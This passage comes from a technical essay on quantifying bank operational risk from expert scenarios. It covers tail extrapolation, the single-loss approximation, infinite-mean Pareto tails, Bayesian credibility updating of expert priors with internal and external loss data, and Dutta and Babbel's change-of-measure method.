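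A second run with new random numbers gives a different answer. Shevchenko measures this error using the fact that the number of simulated totals below the true quantile follows a binomial distribution. With 100,000 simulated years, there is a 95% chance that the true quantile lies between the 121st and the 81st largest totals. For the Pareto severities above, that range runs from about 15% below the estimate to 20% above it. With a million years the error is still about 5% either way, so Kelliher and colleagues reasonably warn that a stable tail figure may take more than a million simulations. They want validators to see evidence that the result has stopped moving as the number of simulations grows.

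Panjer recursion and the fast Fourier transform divide the loss sizes into small steps and calculate the distribution of the total without random draws. Shevchenko says they are a few orders of magnitude faster than simulation. When the tail is heavy, the modeller has to correct the Fourier method, because it moves any probability beyond the end of its grid back to the beginning. Neither these methods nor a longer simulation reduces the error from choosing the wrong curve.

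### The single-loss approximation

A modeller can check the program with a pocket calculator, using the rule from the first section that, for heavy-tailed severities, the annual-loss quantile at level $q$ is near the severity quantile at level $1-(1-q)/\mathrm{E}[N]$. The expected number of events above a very high amount $z$ is $\mathrm{E}[N]\,(1-F(z))$, where $F$ is the severity distribution. When this number is tiny, it approximately equals the probability of at least one such event, and setting it to $1-q$ gives the rule. *Robust Estimation of Operational Risk* (2010) calls the rule the single-loss approximation and credits Böcker and Klüppelberg with showing in 2005 that it holds for high quantiles.

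With three events a year and $q = 0.999$, the 1-in-1,000-year loss is close to the loss that one event in 3,000 exceeds, which is GBP 2,721 million on the Pareto curve and GBP 902 million on the lognormal. This approximation leaves out the year's other events, which cost GBP 30 million on average under the lognormal. Adding that average as a rough correction raises the lognormal figure to about GBP 932 million. Shevchenko mentions a more careful correction for severities with a finite mean.

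The approximation fails when many small losses make up the total. An earlier example had 50 software faults a year, costing EUR 20,000 each on average. If their costs follow an exponential distribution, which has a light tail, the approximation gives a 1-in-1,000-year loss of about EUR 216,000, less than a quarter of the average annual cost of EUR 1 million. *Calculation of aggregate loss distributions* (2010) also finds that the approximation can be very bad and that it improves as the tail gets heavier.

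The formula uses only the average frequency, so replacing the Poisson distribution with one that varies more from year to year, such as the negative binomial, barely changes the extreme quantile of a heavy-tailed scenario. The Pareto figure is more sensitive to the larger severity than to the average frequency. Halving the average from 3 events to 1.5 lowers the figure by 45%, while lowering the larger severity by a quarter, from GBP 80 million to 60 million, lowers the figure by 64%, to GBP 982 million.

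For a rare event the extrapolation is much shorter. If the invented bank loses a data centre once in 50 years, $\mathrm{E}[N]$ is 0.02 and the formula uses the 95% severity quantile. The experts then have to estimate the loss that one data-centre failure in 20 would exceed, and they can at least imagine 20 failures. This is a good reason to define scenarios as rare, serious events where possible.

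The probability attached to each amount still matters a great deal. The data-centre scenario had a moderate version costing EUR 4 million and a severe one costing EUR 200 million. Suppose the modeller uses a lognormal severity with the moderate cost as the median. The 1-in-1,000-year loss is EUR 64 million if one failure in 100 costs more than the severe version, EUR 200 million if one in 20 does, and EUR 606 million if one in ten does. A workshop that produces a "typical" and a "severe" cost without probabilities leaves this choice to the modeller. For this reason, Kelliher and colleagues ask for the results under different percentiles.

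### Which family of curves

The best theoretical argument for a Pareto-type tail comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima and rare exceedances. For a very wide class of distributions, the amounts by which losses exceed a high threshold approach a generalised Pareto distribution as the threshold rises. If the tail is heavy enough, this behaves like the power law above. But the theorem does not establish how high the threshold must be. Shevchenko reports that convergence is extremely slow for the g-and-h distribution, which fits operational losses well, so estimates based on the theorem may be inaccurate. A 1-in-10-year loss may be too low a threshold.

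The lognormal is common in practice. It is easy to fit and often matches the whole body of losses reasonably well, but Shevchenko notes that many modellers consider heavier-tailed distributions more suitable for the extremes. Kelliher and colleagues advise against distributions with four or more parameters because workshop answers are too subjective to support them.

A third answer from the experts gives only limited help in choosing a distribution. For the annual losses in the first example, the 1-in-200-year loss is GBP 177 million under the Weibull, 204 million under the lognormal and 264 million under the Pareto. To tell the Weibull from the lognormal, an expert would have to be accurate to within about 15% on an event that no one in the room has seen. The third answer is more useful as a warning. If it lies far from all three curves, the experts may have been thinking of a different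 event than in their first two answers.

To set capital for large firms, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA, 2026) fits a "calibration-free, fat-tailed distribution" to each scenario's reported numbers and calculates the 1-in-1,000-year loss. It does not name the distribution. For another estimate, based on a firm's largest recorded losses, it uses Pareto distributions whose shape it has fixed for each type of event. Some respondents to its consultation asked it to publish these shapes, but it refused because firms might rely on its parameters instead of doing their own analysis. The reason is sensible, but the refusal means that a bank cannot tell how much of the PRA's figure comes from the curve. The PRA acknowledges that its estimates do not overcome the basic problems of fat tails and scarce data.

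### Infinite means and caps

In the table, a 1-in-50-year loss of GBP 100 million gives a Pareto exponent of exactly 1. At or below this value, the distribution has an infinite mean. For these two questions, the mean is therefore infinite if the 1-in-50-year loss is at least five times the 1-in-10-year loss. An expert who answers "20 and 100" is unlikely to realise that these answers imply an infinite mean.

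Such exponents are common in operational loss data. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) reports that the analysis of 2002 data mentioned in the first section estimated exponents between 0.7 and 1.2 for eight business lines. Six were below 1, two of them significantly so. Other studies found exponents between 0.6 and 0.7 for cyber losses. These estimates come largely from the pooled losses of many firms, and a single bank's scenario may have a thinner tail. According to *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024), nobody can be certain that a given set of real data came from an infinite-mean model.

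No bank can lose an infinite amount of money. Chen and Wang agree that losses have a limit, but argue that infinite-mean models fit many kinds of losses better below that limit. They warn that imposing a cap or a lighter tail may give varying or even misleading results. In the table's "20 and 100" case, the average annual loss is GBP 14.4 million with a cap of GBP 1 billion. A cap of GBP 10 billion raises it to GBP 19.0 million, and each further tenfold increase in the cap adds another GBP 4.6 million. The average therefore depends on the cap, and the two answers contain no information about where to set it.

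The 99.9% quantile is finite even when the mean is not. A cap affects this quantile only when set below it, in which case the cap becomes the quantile. A cap of GBP 400 million would reduce both the Pareto quantile of GBP 1,056 million and the lognormal quantile of GBP 514 million to GBP 400 million, so the capital figure would depend entirely on the justification for the cap.

Kelliher and colleagues accept a cap only where something bounds the loss, such as the size of a portfolio, the number of staff at a site or a legal time limit on claims. The invented bank has 4 million customers, so compensation of EUR 100 each would total at most EUR 400 million. But a court might award EUR 300 each, so only the number of customers is a firm limit. An internal control is not a limit because it can fail, as controls did at Société Générale.

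### Stopping at the 1-in-50-year loss, or going on

Some risk managers would rather stop at the largest loss people can picture. The experts in the first example can explain how their scenario costs GBP 80 million, and a board can decide whether to spend money on preventing it. Nobody has explained how it would cost GBP 1,056 million. That figure assumes that the 1-in-1,000-year event is a larger version of the 1-in-50-year one, when it may have a different cause. Kelliher and colleagues suggest that a typical cyber loss might be a data breach, and an extreme one a breach combined with ransomware, which locks a firm out of its systems. A curve through breach costs contains no information about ransomware. The PRA's form makes this hard to express, because both amounts must belong to the same scenario. A bank can instead treat the combined attack as a separate scenario.

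A bank that stops at the experts' 1-in-50-year loss and holds GBP 80 million against this scenario has a 2% chance each year of losing more, and an 18% chance over ten years. The supervisory standard of the PRA (2026) is comparable to 99.9% over one year, so someone will have to go beyond the experts' answers, and a published formula is easier to challenge than a margin that the finance director adds at the end. Extrapolating also shows differences between scenarios that the 1-in-50-year loss does not. Suppose a second scenario has the same 1-in-50-year loss of GBP 80 million but a 1-in-10-year loss of GBP 40 million. Its 1-in-1,000-year loss is GBP 168 million on the Weibull, 203 million on the lognormal and 291 million on the Pareto. Each figure is well below the first scenario's on the same curve, so the choice of curve can change the estimated size of a tail without changing which risk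 has the more dangerous one.

The case for extrapolating is stronger when the purpose is to set capital than when it is to choose controls. A report can serve both purposes by presenting the experts' estimates separately from the modeller's. For the first example, it would give the workshop's 1-in-50-year loss as GBP 80 million, and the 1-in-1,000-year loss as GBP 350 million to 1.1 billion, the range from three plausible curves. If the experts think the GBP 80 million could as easily be 60 or 100 million, that range widens to between GBP 200 million and 2 billion.

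Before a committee accepts a figure from that range, the facilitator can go back to the experts and ask what would have to happen for the loss to be that large. If they can describe such an event, the bank has a better scenario than before. If they cannot, the figure may be too high, but their inability to describe one is only weak evidence of this, because in early 2007 few people at Société Générale would have thought a EUR 49 billion position possible.

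A capital rule still requires a single number. The bank should choose the family of distributions before the workshops and use it for every scenario unless there is a written reason not to. Otherwise someone who has seen both results can replace a Pareto with a lognormal and halve the capital requirement, and the change will look like a technical detail.

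## Weighting scenario estimates against observed losses

The loss distribution a bank builds from workshop answers may disagree with the bank's own loss records. Shevchenko and Wüthrich (2006), in *The Structural Modelling of Operational Risk via Bayesian inference*, describe an extreme case in which an event with a true rate of once in 100 years happens within the first two years of a bank's loss records. The records alone then give a rate of once in two years, which is 50 times too high.

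For any one risk the chance of this is about 2%, but a bank with 50 such risks should expect it to happen to one of them. Its records would then show one risk with a rate of once in two years and 49 with a rate of zero, and all 50 figures would be wrong. Ignoring the event would also be wrong, because it is some evidence that the bank is more exposed than its experts thought. The bank needs a rule for how far one event should move the estimate.

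### Simple combinations and their faults

Some banks pool their internal and external losses and fit one severity distribution to all of them. The larger set then has the most influence on the result. If a bank adds 50 losses of its own to 5,000 from a consortium, they make up about 1% of the sample. Other banks add the scenarios as extra data points, as 12 of 42 banks did in a Basel Committee survey published in 2009. This distorts the frequency. A loss that experts expect once in 50 years, added to a five-year record, counts as one that happens every five years.

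Another method averages the frequencies as $w\lambda_{\text{int}} + (1-w)\lambda_{\text{ext}}$, where $\lambda_{\text{int}}$ comes from the bank's records, $\lambda_{\text{ext}}$ comes from other banks, and an expert chooses the weight $w$. Suppose that in the opening case the other banks' records give the correct rate of 0.01. The estimate is then about once in four years with $w = 0.5$, and once in 17 years with $w = 0.1$. The method gives no guidance on choosing $w$, and a two-year record gets the same weight as a twenty-year one unless the expert changes it.

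Banks also mix whole severity distributions, weighting the scenarios, the internal data and the external data. A committee may give the scenarios a small weight without realising that they still determine most of the tail. Suppose that the share of events costing more than EUR 100 million is 1 in 100 in the scenario distribution, 1 in 1,000 in the external data and 1 in 10,000 in the internal data. With weights of 20%, 30% and 50%, 1 event in 426 in the mixture costs that much, and the scenarios account for 85% of that share. In the BIS survey, the median contribution of scenarios to capital, among the banks that used them directly, was 84% in Japan and 33% in North America. These medians rest on only five and six banks respectively, but such a large gap is hard to explain by differences in risk alone.

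Shevchenko and Peters consider the minimum-variance principle probably the easiest and most flexible of these procedures. It takes several estimates $\hat\theta_i$ of the same quantity, each with a variance $\sigma_i^2$, and gives the more precise ones more weight:

$$\hat\theta = \sum_i w_i\hat\theta_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{1/\sigma_i^2}{\sum_k 1/\sigma_k^2}$$

If one group of experts estimates 0.05 events a year with a standard deviation of 0.03, and another estimates 0.03 with a standard deviation of 0.01, weighting each estimate by the inverse of its variance gives weights of 10% and 90% and a combined rate of 0.032. If the estimates are independent and unbiased (right on average), these weights give the combined rate the smallest variance of any weights that add up to one.

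Shevchenko and Peters find the assumption of no bias probably reasonable when combining several experts' estimates, or expert estimates with internal data, but questionable when combining internal and external data. Bias in the external data can cause a large error. Suppose that 100 other banks have recorded a total of 20 events over ten years, a rate of 0.02 per bank per year, while the bank itself has had two events in ten years, a rate of 0.2. The external estimate is so precise that it gets 99.9% of the weight, and the bank's own two events raise the combined rate only to 0.0202. At a true rate of 0.02, the chance of two or more events in ten years would be less than one in 50, so this bank's rate is very likely higher than the others' average. The method wrongly treats that average as an estimate of this bank's rate.

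Weighting by precision also fails when the loss record contains no events. The usual estimate of the variance of an estimated Poisson rate is that rate divided by the number of years. With no events, the estimated rate and variance are both zero, so the record seems perfectly precise, gets all the weight and makes the combined risk estimate zero.

### Updating a prior with the record

Bayesian inference avoids these faults by treating the unknown rate itself as uncertain. The workshop supplies a distribution over the possible values of a parameter $\theta$, called the prior, $\pi(\theta)$. The likelihood, $h(x\mid\theta)$, is the probability (or density) of the observed record $x$ if $\theta$ were the true value. Multiplying the two and rescaling gives the posterior, which describes what the bank should believe after seeing the record:

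$$\pi(\theta\mid x) = \frac{h(x\mid\theta)\,\pi(\theta)}{h(x)}$$

Here $h(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Capital depends on the next loss and not on the parameter, so the last step averages over everything the parameter might be. The result is the predictive distribution:

$$f(x_{n+1}\mid x) = \int f(x_{n+1}\mid\theta)\,\pi(\theta\mid x)\,d\theta$$

In the opening case, suppose the experts had given a 90% chance that the rate was once in 100 years, and a 10% chance that the controls were worse than they looked and the rate was once in ten years. Their average rate was 0.019, or once in 53 years. Exactly one event in two years has a probability of 2.0% under the lower rate and 16.4% under the higher one. Multiplying by 90% and 10% gives 0.0176 and 0.0164, so after the event the two rates are almost equally likely, at 52% and 48%. The average rate rises to 0.053,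 or once in 19 years, and the predictive chance of at least one event next year is 5.1%. Nobody had to choose a weight, because the experts' initial doubt determined how far the event moved the estimate.

### The Poisson-gamma model

Experts seldom believe that only two rates are possible, so a modeller needs a continuous prior. For a Poisson frequency $\lambda$ the convenient choice is the gamma distribution, with density

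$$\pi(\lambda) \propto \lambda^{a-1}e^{-b\lambda}$$

where $\propto$ means "proportional to". Its mean is $a/b$, and its coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean, is $1/\sqrt{a}$. If the bank records $n_1,\dots,n_T$ events in $T$ years, $n$ in total, the likelihood is

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} e^{-\lambda}\frac{\lambda^{n_t}}{n_t!} \;\propto\; \lambda^{n}e^{-T\lambda}$$

and the product of prior and likelihood is

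$$\pi(\lambda\mid n_1,\dots,n_T) \propto \lambda^{a+n-1}e^{-(b+T)\lambda}$$

This is again a gamma distribution, with $a+n$ in place of $a$ and $b+T$ in place of $b$. Statisticians call a prior that keeps its form in this way conjugate. The workshop's opinion is worth as much as a record of $b$ years with $a$ events in it, and the modeller simply adds the real record to this imaginary one. The posterior mean is

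$$\frac{a+n}{b+T} = w\,\frac{n}{T} + (1-w)\,\frac{a}{b}, \qquad w = \frac{T}{T+b}$$

The share $w$ is the credibility weight of the observed data. It grows with the length of the record and shrinks as the experts become more certain. It is also the minimum-variance weight if we calculate the record's variance from the experts' rate, which avoids the problem of the clean record.

In Shevchenko and Wüthrich's example, an expert expects 0.5 events a year and gives a two-thirds chance that the true rate lies between 0.25 and 0.75. The gamma distribution with these properties, found numerically, has $a = 3.407$ and $b = 6.8$, so the opinion carries as much weight as 6.8 years of data. (The paper uses the scale, $1/b = 0.147$, instead of $b$.) After one year without an event, the estimated rate falls to 0.436, and after a second to 0.385, or 0.387 without intermediate rounding.

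They then simulated 15 years of events from a Poisson distribution with a true rate of 0.6. The yearly counts were 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 2, 1, 1, 2 and 0. The table compares the plain average of the record with the Bayesian estimate.

| After year | Events so far | Average of the record | Bayesian estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| 12 | 7 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
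| 14 | 10 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| 15 | 10 | 0.67 | 0.61 |

The Bayesian estimate moves less in both directions. It stays above zero through the four quiet years, which had a 9% chance of happening, and overshoots less after the run of events in years 12 to 14. Shevchenko and Peters later extended the series to 25 years with 16 events, which brings the average to 0.64 and the Bayesian estimate to 0.61.

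One simulated record proves little, so the errors given here are root-mean-square errors over all possible records. After five years, the error is 0.35 for the plain average and 0.16 for the Bayesian estimate. But the expert in this example was nearly right. If the expert had started from 0.1 events a year, with the same relative uncertainty, the Bayesian estimate's error would be 0.44 after five years, worse than using the record alone, and still 0.27 after the 15 simulated years. Any bias in the workshop estimate passes into the prior, and a short record removes little of it.

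Updating needs only the current values of $a$ and $b$ and the new year's count. When the bank introduces a new control, the experts may replace $a$ and $b$ with new values and update from those. This is sensible, but it also lets a manager remove the effect of a bad year on the estimate by announcing an improvement. A reviewer should ask for the estimate with and without the replacement.

### How sure the experts are

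Workshops mostly deal with rarer events than these. Suppose the experts expect an event once in 50 years, with a coefficient of variation of 1. Then $a = 1$ and $b = 50$. After ten years without an event, the estimate is $1/60$, or once in 60 years. After ten years with one event, it is $2/60$, or once in 30 years. The table shows how the estimates change if the experts give the same average rate but are more or less sure of it.

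| Coefficient of variation | Range that holds the true rate with 90% probability | Weight of ten years of data | Estimate after no event | Estimate after one event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 in 26 to 1 in 146 years | 5% | 1 in 53 | 1 in 42 |
| 1 | 1 in 17 to 1 in 975 years | 17% | 1 in 60 | 1 in 30 |
| 2 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 3 million years | 44% | 1 in 90 | 1 in 18 |

All three groups of experts would write "once in 50 years" on the form. If the bank records only this figure, the modeller has to make up the number that determines how much weight the bank's data get. The same problem arises in insurance. *Informed censoring* (2022) combines expert information with claims data to estimate the tail, and it lists as a shortcoming that there is no automatic way to set the quality of the expert information when experts give only point estimates.

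The experiments described earlier showed that people tend to give ranges that are too narrow. Experts who state a range of 26 to 146 years when 17 to 975 would reflect their uncertainty cut the weight of a ten-year record from 17% to 5%. Overconfidence therefore distorts the estimate and also limits how much the loss record can correct it. At the other extreme, the gamma prior in the last row, with a coefficient of variation of 2, implies that the event may be practically impossible, which few experts mean when they say that they are very unsure. For most rare scenarios a coefficient of variation of about 1 seems a reasonable starting point, and the modeller should read the implied range back to the experts before using it.

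A best estimate and a range with a stated probability are enough to determine a gamma prior, as in Shevchenko and Wüthrich's example. *Incorporating Expert Opinion on Observable Quantities into Statistical Models* (2023) offers a general framework for building priors from opinions about observable quantities. When experts give several severity quantiles, Shevchenko and Peters suggest putting separate priors on the lowest quantile and on the gaps between successive ones. The gaps cannot be negative, so the quantiles stay in order, and independence is a more reasonable assumption for the gaps than for the quantiles themselves.

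Disagreement among experts is also informative. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026) describes a cyber risk model that uses each expert's median and 90% quantile for how well a control works. It fits a distribution to each pair and averages the distributions, so the average is wide when the experts disagree. Until observations narrow this average, the model uses the lowest of several central values as a cautious estimate of the control's effectiveness. But the model weights the experts by how they rate their own expertise, which is poor evidence of accuracy.

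With a long enough record, the posterior becomes very narrow, as if the bank knew the rate exactly. This certainty is false because laws, systems and staff change over that time. Shevchenko and Wüthrich suggest a lower limit on the remaining uncertainty, such as 5%, as in the Swiss Solvency Test, the Swiss capital rules for insurers.

### Updating the size of losses

For severities the simplest model is the lognormal distribution, with parameters $\mu$ and $\sigma$ as before. Suppose for now that the modeller knows $\sigma$. The experts' opinion about $\mu$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma_0$. After $n$ losses whose logarithms average $\bar y$, the posterior is again normal, with mean

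$$w\,\bar y + (1-w)\,\mu_0, \qquad w = \frac{n}{n+\sigma^2/\sigma_0^2}$$

The expert's opinion counts for as much as $\sigma^2/\sigma_0^2$ recorded losses. In Shevchenko and Wüthrich's example, $\sigma$ is 2, and an expert puts the average loss at 10, with a two-thirds chance that it lies between 8 and 12. This gives $\mu_0 = 0.28$ and $\sigma_0 = 0.21$, so the opinion counts for about 90 losses. Few people who have seen only a handful of large losses can know the average to within 20%. If the bank records ten losses that are typically 2.7 times as large as the expert thought, the estimate of the typical loss rises by only about 10%. If the expert claimed to know the average only to within a factor of 2.6, $\sigma_0$ would be 1, the opinion would count for four losses, and the same ten losses would double the estimate.

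Assuming that $\sigma$ is known leaves out the more important uncertainty, because $\sigma$ controls how heavy the tail is. Shevchenko and Wüthrich also give a joint prior for both parameters, which are then updated together using the losses. To set this prior, they would ask experts for the ratio between two severity quantiles, which determines $\sigma$.

For losses above a high threshold $L$ the matching pair is a Pareto distribution and a gamma prior on its exponent $\alpha$. Each loss $x_i$ adds a term to

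$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\frac{x_i}{L}$$

and the likelihood is proportional to $\alpha^n e^{-\alpha S}$. A gamma prior with parameters $a$ and $b$ therefore becomes a gamma posterior with $a+n$ and $b+S$, and the estimate of the exponent is $(a+n)/(b+S)$. The losses alone would give $n/S$. (One equation in Shevchenko and Wüthrich's paper prints this fraction upside down.)

The earlier example with three events a year had a Pareto exponent of 1.16 for losses above GBP 20 million, and a 1-in-1,000-year loss of GBP 2.7 billion. Suppose the experts attach a coefficient of variation of 0.5 to this exponent, so that $a = 4$ and $b = 3.45$. Over the next ten years the bank has the expected three losses above the threshold. They are GBP 25, 40 and 200 million, which gives $S = 3.22$. The losses alone imply an exponent of 0.93 and a 1-in-1,000-year loss of GBP 9.1 billion. The combined exponent is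 1.05, which implies a 1-in-1,000-year loss of GBP 4.6 billion.

That figure uses a single value of the exponent. The full predictive distribution, which averages over the posterior, gives GBP 88 billion. The posterior puts about a 50% probability on exponents below 1, where the mean loss is infinite, and these low exponents dominate the far tail. In the lognormal example with $\sigma_0 = 1$ and ten losses, averaging over $\mu$ raises the 99.9% severity quantile by only about a quarter.

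Shevchenko and Wüthrich avoid infinite means by cutting off the prior for the exponent below a chosen minimum. If the modeller rules out exponents below 1, the GBP 88 billion falls to about 2 billion, but no future loss, however large, can then push the exponent below the minimum. In their own example the minimum is 2 and the simulated losses have an exponent of 4, which gives a far lighter tail than the exponents of 0.7 to 1.2 that researchers have estimated for bank losses. A minimum of 2 would exclude most of the exponents observed in the industry. With so few losses, the minimum largely determines the result, so a committee should see it listed as an assumption next to the capital figure.

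### Internal data, external data and experts together

The models so far combine two sources, but Basel II asked for internal data, external data and scenarios. In *The Quantification of Operational Risk using Internal Data, Relevant External Data*, Lambrigger, Shevchenko and Wüthrich use the external data for the prior and treat both the bank's losses and its experts' opinions as evidence about the bank:

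$$\pi(\theta\mid x,\delta) \;\propto\; \pi(\theta)\prod_{k=1}^{K} f_1(x_k\mid\theta)\prod_{m=1}^{M} f_2(\delta_m\mid\theta)$$

Here $x_1,\dots,x_K$ are the losses and $\delta_1,\dots,\delta_M$ the opinions. The prior describes how $\theta$ varies from bank to bank, which corrects the problem in the minimum-variance example. If banks average 0.02 events a year and their rates have a coefficient of variation of 1, the estimate for the bank with two events in ten years is $3/60$ a year, or one event in 20 years, instead of 0.0202 a year.

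In the lognormal case the estimate of $\mu$ is a weighted average of the industry's mean, the bank's own mean and the experts' mean. The weights are proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\sigma_0^2}, \qquad \frac{K}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \frac{M}{\xi^2}$$

where $\sigma_0$ is the spread between banks, $\sigma$ the spread of single losses and $\xi$ the spread of the experts' opinions. With $\sigma_0 = 1$, $\sigma = 2$, $\xi = 1$, ten losses and four experts, the industry gets 13% of the weight, the bank's losses 33% and the experts 53%.

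The frequency version has no such simple formula, because the posterior belongs to the less familiar generalised inverse Gaussian family. Lambrigger and colleagues tested it on the same 15 simulated years, with the gamma distribution from the earlier example representing industry data and one expert who estimated 0.7 events a year. After the four quiet years their formula gives 0.50, against 0.32 without the expert and a true rate of 0.6. With an expert who estimated 0.4 it gives 0.38, still better than no expert, and they take this as a sign of robustness. But the record happened to start with quiet years, so even an expert who was too optimistic pulled the estimate towards the true rate. If the first four years had been bad, the same expert would have pulled it towards a figure that was too low.

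Two of the model's assumptions deserve more suspicion. The first is that the experts are right on average. Lambrigger and colleagues concede that perhaps only a regulator, who can compare all banks, would notice if they were not. The second is that the experts are independent. Inviting eight experts instead of four would raise their combined weight in the lognormal example from 53% to 70%, even though the extra four work in the same bank and have read the same evidence pack. Lambrigger and colleagues themselves doubt that adding experts could ever bring certainty. A cautious modeller can count the whole workshop as one or two opinions.

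The spread between banks is also hard to measure. Part of the difference between their recorded rates is luck, which has to be subtracted. If 100 banks each have ten years of records and a true average rate of once in 50 years, the standard error of the remaining variance is larger than the variance itself. The formula may give a negative variance, which Shevchenko and Wüthrich replace with zero. So the "data-based" prior for the rarest events also contains a good deal of judgement.

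The same idea works inside one bank. Bühlmann, Shevchenko and Wüthrich (2007), in *A "Toy" Model for Operational Risk Quantification using Credibility Theory*, estimate the Pareto exponent of each risk category partly from the bank's other categories. In their example, which has ten categories with ten losses each, a category's own estimate gets a weight of 0.45 and the bank-wide estimate 0.55, so one large loss can't transform its category's estimate. Industry data then adjust the bank-wide estimate. Experts only have to say how the categories differ, which is easier than estimating exponents. But the results can be too sensitive to these judgements, according to the later three-source paper.

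The weights given to experts can fail to reflect the loss data. In a study of one medium-sized bank, *The Bayesian Approach to Capital Allocation at Operational Risk*, Habachi and Benbachir (2020) scored experts on criteria such as experience and statistical training, and converted the scores into weights between 10% and 75%. The published figures imply that the experts received 25% in all seven risk categories. In one category the records gave an average of 38.7 events and the experts expected 5.8, so the combined figure was 30.5. In a Poisson-gamma model the weight would depend on the length of the record and on how sure the experts were, and a record with so many events would normally outweigh the experts' estimate almost completely. Habachi and Benbachir acknowledge that their process is very sensitive to the choice of scoring tool.

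### Counting the same loss twice

All these formulas assume that the experts formed their opinion without using the data that will later update it. Lambrigger and colleagues state this assumption and consider it reasonable if experts give their opinions regardless of the observed losses. A well-run workshop deliberately breaks it by giving the experts an evidence pack that contains the bank's own losses and those of other firms.

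Suppose experts who had seen no data would estimate one event in 100 years, with a coefficient of variation of 1. If the bank then has one event in ten years, the correct estimate becomes $2/110$, or once in 55 years. Experts who have already read the record and weighed it perfectly will also say once in 55 years. A modeller who updates their answer with the same ten years counts the record twice and gets $3/120$, or once in 40 years. If the record has no events, counting it twice makes the risk look smaller than it is. In both cases the result also looks more certain than it should.

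External losses can also be counted twice, though less directly. For example, a rival's EUR 200 million outage may go into the evidence pack and raise the experts' estimate, while also appearing in the consortium database that the modeller uses to estimate the industry prior. The Basel Committee's rules for the AMA made this likely by requiring external data in both the scenario analysis and the capital model. Their warning against double counting covered only qualitative assessments and risk mitigants, not losses. In 2006 the Committee found that many banks had not yet worked out how to avoid counting the effects of their data twice.

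The cleanest remedy is to separate the evidence by date. The experts see all the evidence up to the day of the workshop, the bank treats their estimate as a posterior that already includes the loss record, and only data from later years update it. Shevchenko and Wüthrich's example works this way, since the quiet years come after the expert gives an estimate. The drawback is that the experts have to weigh the past record in their heads, and people tend to give recent events too much weight. As a check, the modeller can ask someone who has not seen the bank's losses for a prior, update it with the formula, and compare the two results.

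Separating the evidence by source is harder. A bank could withhold its internal losses from the experts and let the formula add them, but the people who know a process best usually remember its worst failures. External data are easier to divide. The workshop can use other banks' losses to understand how an event unfolds and what it costs, while the model uses the consortium data only for frequency or leaves them out for that scenario. Whichever division a bank chooses, it can list the largest internal and external losses and note where each one entered the calculation, so that a reviewer can check whether any was counted twice.

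## Other ways of adding scenarios to a loss model

A Bayesian update requires an opinion about a parameter and a measure of how sure the experts are of it. Most workshops produce something simpler, such as "a fraud loss of more than EUR 15 million, once in 20 years". Several methods apply such a statement directly to the loss distribution. They still matter after the end of the AMA, because banks' internal models widely use the loss distribution approach, according to *Modeling dependency between operational risk losses and macroeconomic variables* (2026).

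An invented example helps to compare them. A bank has 25 fraud losses a year, and a lognormal distribution with a median of EUR 20,000 and $\sigma = 2$ fits them well. Under this distribution, a loss above EUR 15 million happens on average once in 86 years, and the single-loss approximation gives a 1-in-1,000-year loss of EUR 53 million. The experts expect a loss above EUR 15 million once in 20 years, or one in every 500 fraud losses.

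### Dutta and Babbel's change of measure

Dutta and Babbel (2014), in *Scenario Analysis in the Measurement of Operational Risk Capital*, fit a curve to the historical losses and then adjust it to account for the scenarios. They had seen banks treat scenarios as extra losses and arrive at capital figures as high as 1,000 times the value of the firm.

The method needs a severity and a frequency distribution, plus a range of amounts and a frequency for each scenario. If the experts give a single amount, the modeller turns it into a range by going 15% to 20% either side. The calculation then has four steps:

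1. The program takes the longest period in any scenario, say 62 years, and simulates that many years of losses from the historical model.
2. It counts the simulated losses in each scenario's range. If there are fewer than the scenario implies, it draws the missing ones from the part of the historical curve inside the range and adds them.
3. It refits the same type of curve to the enlarged sample and calculates the capital.
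4. It repeats all this 10,000 times and takes the median capital figure.

Dutta and Babbel illustrate the procedure with five scenarios from a bank, whose figures they altered to protect it:

| Scenario | Range (USD thousand) | Stated frequency | Losses implied in 62 years | After allowing for overlaps | Losses in the simulated sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 to 147 | 1 in 25 years | 2.5 | 2 | 320 |
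| 2 | 74 to 294 | 1 in 20 years | 3.1 | 5 | 104 |
| 3 | 88 to 588 | 1 in 5 years | 12.4 | 17 | 5 |
| 4 | 500 to 1,200 | 1 in 10 years | 6.2 | 8 | 2 |
| 5 | 1,169 to 1,292 | 1 in 62 years | 1 | 1 | 1 |

About 18% of scenario 3's range lies inside scenario 4's, so the method adds 18% of 12.4 to 6.2 and rounds the result to 8. The sample then needs 12 more losses for scenario 3 and up to six for scenario 4, fewer if some of the 12 fall into both ranges. The other three scenarios don't change the sample. The overlap rule assumes that each scenario's losses are spread evenly over its range, but heavy-tailed losses cluster near the lower end, so the rule probably requires too many losses in scenario 4. The altered data are also implausible, since at least 99 of the 104 losses in scenario 2's range would have to lie between USD 74,000 and 88,000.

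The change of measure is the probability of a scenario's range on the new curve divided by its probability on the old one. Dutta and Babbel calculated it for 16 scenarios at a large institution, using five curves that all passed the usual tests of fit to its losses. These are the results for the most severe scenario:

| Curve | Change of measure, this scenario alone | With all 16 scenarios |
|---|---|---|
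| Loglogistic | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| Burr | 1.7 | 8.8 |
| Generalised Pareto | 2.0 | 10.0 |
| Lognormal | 2.8 | 34.0 |
| GB2 (a four-parameter relative of the Burr) | 4.1 | 24.2 |

They conclude that the loglogistic is the best choice because it needs the least change to accommodate the scenarios, even though the Burr fitted the losses better. A plot of the tail of the enlarged sample also favoured the loglogistic. They could not publish capital figures for the bank.

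A low change of measure, however, can mean either that the historical curve already agreed with the scenario or that refitting hardly moved the curve. In the fraud example, the program simulates 20 years, or about 500 losses. In most runs none exceeds EUR 15 million, so it adds one that does. Refitting the lognormal to 501 losses raises $\sigma$ from 2 to about 2.02, and the frequency of losses above EUR 15 million rises from once in 86 years to once in 73. The change of measure is 1.2, but matching the experts' estimate would require 4.3. The 1-in-1,000-year loss rises only from EUR 53 million to 59 million.

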